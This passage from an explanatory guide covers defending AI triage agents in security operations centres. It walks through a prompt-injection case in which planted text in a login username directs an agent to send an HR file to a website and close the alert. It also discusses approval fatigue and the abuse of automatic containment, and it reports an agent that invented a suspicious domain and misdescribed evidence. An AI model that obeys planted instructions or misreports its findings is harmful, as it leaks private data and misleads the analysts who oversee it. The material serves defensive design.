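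Progent also had trouble with large sets of tools. In AgentDyn, it reduced GPT-4o's completion rate from 53% to 7% because it gradually blocked tools that the agent needed. Fixed rules for each type of alert are less flexible, but a SOC can test them in advance.

Outgoing connections need a separate limit. The network should block all destinations except those on a short list, and a program should build each request. A reputation lookup, for example, needs to send only the network address from the alert. The limit should also cover images and links in the agent's answers. Somebody has to review the list, because the Salesforce attack used an approved domain that had expired.

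A sandbox is useful if the agent has to run code, for example to examine a suspicious script. The sandbox should have no company credentials and no internet access, and the SOC should delete it afterwards. But as Tallam and Miller point out, a sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing functions it is allowed to use. If the agent can send email from inside the sandbox, planted text can still make it email private data.

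Separating networks has a similar weakness. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) warn in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that an agent connected to several MCP servers can carry data between networks the company meant to keep apart. The policy check therefore has to cover all the servers together.

### One poisoned log entry, two agents

Suppose the intruder deliberately fails a login at 02:31, entering planted text as the username, then signs in as the accountant at 02:40. In the text, he claims that his Singapore IP address belongs to an approved company service and instructs the agent to send the accountant's HR file to a website and close the alert.

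The table compares an unprotected agent with a design that combines a fixed plan, a tool-less reader and a policy check.

| Stage | Unprotected agent | Separated design |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for failed logins | The full log entry enters the conversation | The username goes into a variable that the planning model can't see |
| Reading the username | A model with access to every tool reads it | A model without tools reads it and answers "password guessing", "other" or "unclear" |
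| Checking HR | The agent opens the accountant's whole file | The plan allows only a yes-or-no travel check |
| Contacting the website | The agent sends the file's contents | The plan contains no such request, and the network would block it |
| Closing the alert | The agent dismisses it as harmless | The policy check blocks the dismissal because the device is unfamiliar |
| Reporting to the analyst | The agent describes the address as an approved service | A program copies the time and address from the log, and labels the reader's comments as untrusted |

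In the separated design, the theft and the dismissal fail even if the reader believes everything in the planted text. The attacker can still cause some harm:

- He can make the reader answer "other" instead of "password guessing". If the plan searches for other targeted accounts only after a "password guessing" answer, the agent will skip that search.
- He can influence the reader's comments, and an analyst may believe them despite the label.
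- He can plant text in thousands of entries to produce "unclear" answers and overwhelm the analysts.

This protection depends on the policy rules. If the SOC let the agent dismiss alerts whenever the reader answered "other", the attacker could close the alert without breaking any of the design's guarantees. None of these studies tested this combination on security alerts, so a team should try it on simulated attacks first.

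### What to log for a later investigation

Suppose the SOC discovers a week later that an agent wrongly dismissed the Singapore alert. To find out whether planted text caused the mistake, investigators need six kinds of information about each step.

| What to log | Example | What it helps investigators find out |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The SIEM entry's number, the field and its trust label | Who could have written the text |
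| Query | The exact search, including the account and time range | Whether the agent looked in the right place |
| Result | The number of records, any error and a digital fingerprint of the full result | What the agent received, and whether the stored copy has changed |
| Influence on the decision | The records in the model's context, and the variables behind each tool call | Which records could have affected the verdict |
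| Identity used | The analyst or schedule that started the case, and the account that made the call | Whose permissions the agent used |
| Policy outcome | The rule and its version, and whether it allowed the call | Why the dismissal went through |

The full results can stay in the restricted store for private data, while the long-term log keeps only their fingerprints. If the policy check blocks a call, the team should save the full results of that case, since the block may be the first sign of an attack. Errico and colleagues warn that logs may not reveal attacks that resemble normal use, so a blocked call should also raise its own alert.

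The hardest thing to establish is which records influenced the agent's actions. With an unprotected agent, any record in the conversation could have affected every later step. The model's explanation is weak evidence because the planted text may have shaped that too. FIDES-style labels narrow the possibilities by showing which untrusted data the planning model had seen before each tool call.

Investigators can also rerun the case several times each with and without the suspicious record. If the verdicts consistently differ between the two sets, the record probably influenced the verdict. The reruns need the same model version, instructions, tool definitions and policy rules as the original run, so the log should identify all four. Investigators should use a sandbox with simulated tools, because the planted text could manipulate the agent again.

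## Which actions should wait for a person, and when does approval work?

Logs can show why an agent wrongly dismissed the Singapore alert, but only after the intruder has been inside for a week. An approval gate, which holds an action until an authorised person accepts or rejects it, could prevent the mistake. The gate works only if that person notices something is wrong, and people who approve requests all day often don't. A SOC should therefore use approval for relatively few actions and make each request easy to check.

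### Sorting actions by the harm they can do

Four questions help decide whether an action should wait:

- Can the SOC undo it, and how quickly?
- How many people or systems does it affect?
- What does an hour's delay cost?
- Could an attacker have written the evidence for it?

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends a similar classification by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The question about evidence matters because an attacker may want the agent to take an action that looks safe and reversible, such as disabling the account of the analyst investigating the attack.

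The settings below are a proposal, and no study has tested them together.

| Action | What a mistake does | What an hour's delay does | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query a connected system | Exposes data that nobody can take back | Stalls the investigation | Automatic, within the limits for the case |
| Add an internal comment | Misleads a colleague until someone corrects it | Little | Automatic, labelled as the agent's |
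| Dismiss an alert | Leaves an intruder inside, and nobody may look again | Lengthens the queue | Approval, until the agent passes tests on that type of alert |
| End a user's sessions | Makes one person sign in again | Lets the intruder keep working | Automatic |
| Isolate a laptop | Stops one person working | Lets malware spread | Automatic with expiry |
| Isolate a server | Can stop a service for everyone | Lets malware spread | Approval |
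| Disable an ordinary account | Locks one person out | Lets the intruder keep working | Automatic with expiry |
| Disable an administrator's account | Can lock out the people who would undo it | Lets a powerful intruder keep working | Approval |
| Block one outside address at the firewall | Can cut off a supplier that shares the address | Leaves one route open | Approval, with expiry |
| Change access policy or a general firewall rule | Affects the whole company, and may let outsiders in | Usually little | Two-person approval |
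| Change DNS records | Can redirect the company's web and email traffic | Usually little | Forbidden |
| Delete logs, or change the agent's own permissions | Destroys evidence or removes the other limits | None | Forbidden |

The automatic responses in the table need at least one supporting record that the attacker couldn't have written. If the only evidence against an employee is a ticket description, which an attacker could have written, the agent should ask a person for approval before it ends her sessions or disables her account.

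DNS changes are forbidden because alert triage almost never requires them and the GhostJacking attack showed the harm they can cause. The agent can still propose a change for an engineer to make by hand.

### Why dismissal needs control

Wrongly dismissing an alert can do harm even though it changes no account, device or rule. Nobody complains about a wrong dismissal as they would about a wrongly disabled account, so the login that triggered the alert may never be checked again. The standard agents in ALERT-BENCH often dismissed alerts wrongly.

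Asking an analyst to approve each dismissal may not help much. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 months in a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts and built an agent called the Companion. The Companion could search the SOC's systems but not change them, and it drafted a report that an analyst could edit before closing the ticket.

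Six analysts used the Companion on 108 tickets. They closed as harmless 26 of the 40 tickets it had called uncertain and 7 of the 30 it had called malicious. The published counts imply that they agreed with all 38 of its harmless verdicts. They never added a response that the Companion hadn't recommended.

All 38 verdicts may have been right, since most alerts are harmless. However, nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study can't show whether the analysts would have caught a wrong dismissal.

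Dismissal therefore needs controls that don't depend on an approver's attention. A policy check outside the model can require evidence the attacker couldn't write, such as a device the identity system recognises. The SIEM can reopen a dismissed alert if the same account or device raises another within two weeks. Analysts can also reinvestigate a random sample of dismissed alerts without seeing the agent's verdict.

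### The case for automatic containment

Containment means limiting what an intruder can reach, for example by isolating a laptop or disabling an account. At 02:40 there may be nobody awake to approve it, and an on-call analyst could need twenty minutes to get to a computer and understand the case.

Attackers can do a lot in that time. SANS, a security training organisation, estimates that AI-driven attacks gain permissions and move between machines about 47 times faster than human benchmarks. The figure comes from a promotional page and combines research by several organisations, so it is only a rough guide.

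Staff shortages strengthen the argument. Microsoft cites a figure that 42% of alerts go uninvestigated because teams lack capacity, though it sells products to fill that gap. A SOC that leaves that many alerts uninvestigated can't also approve every response within minutes.

In a ransomware attack that Microsoft (2026) describes, automatic containment blocked thousands of sign-in and access attempts and slowed the attacker down. But the attacker still had other privileged accounts and used them to distribute a policy that turned off Defender's protections. Microsoft believes the customer would have fared far worse without containment, which is plausible, though a single case can't prove it.

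### How an attacker could lock out the administrators

An attacker who understands the containment rules can try to trigger them against the defenders. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a paper on this by SANS Institute student Marcio Enriquez, who built a test network with 18 user identities and imitated an attacker using several of them. Defender's automatic response disabled all 18, including the domain administrator, which made the whole domain inaccessible.

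Enriquez had to produce convincing signs of an attack across several accounts. Misleading a language model that reads tickets and logs might take less effort, because one planted record could be enough.

Automatic containment can also confuse the people it is meant to help. In a 2025 incident, an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise Defender had done this, so they thought the attack was spreading and called in the security leadership. Every automatic action should therefore trigger an immediate alert to the SOC that identifies the product and rule behind it.

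Microsoft, which didn't comment on Enriquez's paper, advises customers to leave automatic disruption on and exclude particular users, devices or addresses where necessary. It says Defender isolates a device only when its verdict meets a 99% precision threshold, so about 1 isolation in 100 would hit a healthy device. That rate may not hold when someone imitates an attack to trigger the response.

Excluding administrators is awkward because attackers want their accounts most. Microsoft Defender's predictive shielding can restrict even domain administrators when it predicts that an attacker will use their accounts. A compromise is to let the agent end an administrator's sessions and require a new sign-in with a second factor, while a person decides whether to disable the account. The company should also keep at least two emergency administrator accounts that automatic responses can't affect,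 store their credentials offline, and raise an alert whenever anyone uses them.

### Containment that ends by itself

Automatic containment is much easier to accept when it has a time limit. Defender's new device isolation has one, and it leaves the device connected to Microsoft's security services so analysts can keep investigating.

In the Singapore case, the agent could end the accountant's sessions at 02:41, disable her account for four hours and page the on-call analyst. If she really is in Singapore, she loses up to four hours of work. If the agent does this to 300 employees a year and is wrong 1% of the time, the company loses about 12 working hours. Even a much higher error rate would probably do less harm than one intruder left undisturbed for four hours.

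The attacker can also wait for the block to expire. So the company should reset the accountant's password before her account is restored, and confirm her identity by a method that doesn't depend on her email or a recently added phone. The on-call analyst should get a reminder an hour before the block expires and be able to extend it.

A separate program should run the timer, because the agent might fail or still be influenced by planted text. It should also limit how many accounts the agent can disable. A limit of three an hour would have left 15 of the 18 identities in Enriquez's test working. It would also slow the response to a real attack on 50 accounts, so the program should immediately page someone who can lift the limit when the agent reaches it.

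### What happens when people approve requests all day

Approval fatigue means people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the problem among users of its coding agent, who by default had to approve every command and file change.

Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove people were careless. Anthropic also had a research company test 1,053 paid professionals on a coding task and, in each session, replace the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

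Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that uses a model to judge each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own systems, so they had less reason to be careful than an analyst who might lock out a whole department. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most approvals with its automatic check. Still, the difference is very large, and the commands were supposed to be easy to recognise as dangerous.

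Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but notes that the automatic check still lets through 11% of dangerous commands. The check may also add less protection against planted instructions than it seems. In an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models with the check on. The average success rate without the check was only 0.09%, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. The evaluators had developed those attacks against an older model.

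People who get too many approval requests may also turn off the approval requirement. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A SOC should prevent individual analysts from bypassing approval.

### When people read the request and still get it wrong

Automation bias is a different problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Someone with only one request to review can still make this mistake.

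In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and correct advice led them to fix a mistake in 29. The 560 include assessments where the advice was correct, so the rate when the advice was wrong was higher than 7%. Time pressure didn't make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

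The evidence from SOC analysts is more encouraging. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts kept at least some of the Companion's text in 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. They deleted its recommended action in 34 tickets and usually kept the rest of the report. In one ticket, the Companion made up a suspicious web domain, and an analyst caught this by asking where the domain had come from.

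But these were experienced analysts who chose to use an experimental tool and knew they were responsible for the result. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that trust could change if management officially adopted the tool. In 26 tickets, the analysts also deleted the Companion's statement that it was uncertain. They often had good reason, because they knew which odd behaviour was normal at the university, but the next person to read the ticket would see only a firm verdict.

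There is little other evidence about approvals in SOCs. According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), few studies have tested how signals such as a confidence score affect analysts' decisions to escalate. The figures on approval fatigue come from coding, so a SOC should measure approval fatigue among its own analysts.

### 2,000 requests or 200?

If an agent makes 2,000 approval requests a day and each takes one minute to review, the reviews take about 33 hours, more than four analysts can complete in a full eight-hour shift. With 200 requests a day, the reviews take 3.3 hours.

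One minute is optimistic for a serious decision. The three analysts who used the Companion most had median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per ticket, though these include interruptions and the Companion's investigation time. At 7.6 minutes each, 200 requests would take about 25 hours. One analyst could review roughly 60 in a shift, and Anthropic's testers were missing nearly everything by that point.

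Software therefore has to handle most requests before they reach a person. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a prototype for its coding agents in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. A SOC can do much of this filtering with fixed rules for each type of action, which an attacker can't manipulate with persuasive text.

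The SOC can also combine related actions into one request. If the same malware infects six laptops, the agent can present one plan for the incident instead of six separate requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some probably disliked the plan, but the rejections suggest that users read the plans. However, a reviewer can miss a harmful step among five sensible ones, so two-person actions should always have their own request.

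Shortening the queue solves only part of the problem. Suppose 4 requests a day are harmful, and all 4 are among the 200 that reach a person. Approvers would stop one harmful request every five days if they caught 5% of them, or about two every three days if they caught 17%. Most would still get through, so the requests also have to improve.

### What an approval request should contain

Suppose the agent wants to dismiss the Singapore alert because it found a travel booking. A useful request would look like this.

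| Part of the request | Singapore example |
|---|---|
| Exact action and target | Dismiss the alert about the accountant's 02:40 login; change nothing else |
| Original records | The login entry and the booking, as the identity and travel systems returned them |
| Who could have written them | The identity system recorded the login; anyone with the accountant's password could have entered the booking |
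| Contrary evidence | Someone registered a new second factor nine minutes before the login; the search for a helpdesk request failed |
| How to undo it | Reopen the alert, though an intruder could act in the meantime |
| Expiry | The approval lapses after 15 minutes, or sooner if the action or any of the records changes |

With only the first two rows, many analysts would probably accept the request. The next two give them a reason to reject it.

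An ordinary program should build most of the approval request from the tool results, because planted text could influence anything the model writes. The program can keep the model's explanation in a separate, labelled field. It should send the request through a channel that the accounts in the case can't control, and it should never accept approval from the account under investigation.

Original records also make analysts more willing to rely on an agent. The Companion first described its search results in text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. After Banstola and colleagues added screenshots taken directly from the source systems, analysts used it on another 105 tickets over the next two months and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of them. The researchers changed other things too, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase. An authentic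 screenshot can also show a forged booking, so the request has to state who could have written each record.

Approval is much weaker when the approver sees only the agent's summary. In one ticket, an alert included a link to a known malware sample as background information. The Companion reported the malware as though it were on the computer and claimed that the computer's traffic matched it, although it had found no matching activity there. The original alert showed that the link was only a reference, but an approver who saw only the summary would not have known that. If planted text has misled the agent, the summary will repeat the attacker's claims in the agent's words.

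When an action needs two approvers, each should see the records and decide before learning the other's answer. Otherwise the second approver may simply trust the first. One of them should be responsible for the system that would change.

### The April 2026 guidance and current products

Agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the NSA (2026) announced on 30 April. It recommends that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. It also recommends that a person approve high-impact actions beforehand and review requests to delete logs before any are deleted. The table compares some of these recommendations with two products.

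| Recommendation | Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption | Claude Code's auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| People decide when approval is necessary | Administrators set automation levels for groups of devices and exclude users, devices or addresses | Administrators choose the default mode and can add actions to block; a model judges individual actions |
| A person approves high-impact actions first | Defender acts first, and staff can reverse the action | The check blocks actions it considers risky; Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves |
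| An uncertain agent stops and asks | Defender acts only on high-confidence verdicts | The user gets manual approval requests after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session |
| Staff can reverse mistakes | Staff can re-enable accounts and release devices | The check tries to block irreversible actions before they run |

Defender departs furthest from the recommendation on prior approval. That is defensible for one laptop or one ordinary account, where waiting can do more harm than a short mistake, but harder to defend for a domain administrator's account. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how staff can reverse an action in Defender's Action center, but they need a working account to get there. The consequences could also extend to Okta and Amazon's cloud, where Microsoft is previewing automatic actions.

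Claude Code is a coding agent, though the GhostJacking research showed that engineers also use it to investigate logs. Its automatic check is separate from the agent, so the agent doesn't approve its own actions. But a model still makes decisions that the agencies want people to define in advance. A SOC that uses Claude Code should therefore add fixed rules for the forbidden actions.

Splunk, which makes a SIEM, recommends something closer to the guidance. In *MCP and the Agentic SOC*, Baez describes an agent that collects evidence, proposes a response and then waits for an analyst. He suggests that disabling privileged accounts, deleting data and blocking business-critical infrastructure may always need authorisation. The article doesn't report test results.

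The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. The agents' agreement adds little assurance if they all read the same record planted by an attacker, so at least one should use evidence from a source the attacker can't write to.

They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out a security agent that reads HR records or disables accounts. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more positive about defensive uses but still recommended starting with lower-risk tasks and giving agents more autonomy only as evidence of their reliability improves. For a SOC, that means starting with read-only tools and internal comments.

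### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

Neither the agencies nor Baez specifies how much evidence a team needs before it removes an approval gate. The team can start with a trial in which the agent records what it would do but doesn't act. Analysts make their own decisions without seeing the agent's, and the team compares the two. Microsoft does something similar when it runs Defender's new detectors in audit mode before a broad release.

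The number of trials depends on the error rate the team can accept. If the agent makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the true error rate is probably below about 3/n, with 95% confidence:

- With no wrong decisions in 300 trial containments, the rate is probably below 1%.
- With no missed attacks in 60 simulated attacks, the rate is probably below 5%.

The team should count each type of action and alert separately, because an agent that handles phishing emails well may still be bad at judging logins. The trials should also include forged records and planted text.

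Checking a few dismissed alerts each day isn't enough to detect missed attacks. Suppose the agent dismisses 500 alerts a day, 1 in 1,000 of them is an attack, and analysts investigate 20 at random. The agent would miss an attack about every two days, but the analysts would find one only about every 50 days. The team therefore needs to keep running simulated attacks after the agent starts dismissing alerts on its own.

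The approvers need testing too. A team can occasionally insert a request that looks harmful but does nothing if approved, much as Anthropic's study did. If approvers miss most of these, their approval provides little protection. The team should then send them fewer requests, improve what the requests contain or forbid the action, rather than stop supervising the agent.

The team should withdraw autonomy faster than it grants it. One missed real attack, one locked-out administrator or one action based only on evidence an attacker could have written is enough to return that type of action to manual approval. A program can do this automatically, and people can investigate afterwards. The team should also repeat the trials when it changes the model, its instructions or its connected servers, since the old error rate may no longer apply.

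Analysts have to be able to do the agent's work themselves. Near the end of Banstola and colleagues' study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." A SOC whose analysts depend on its agent this much would struggle to switch it off during an attack, so every analyst should regularly handle some alerts without it.
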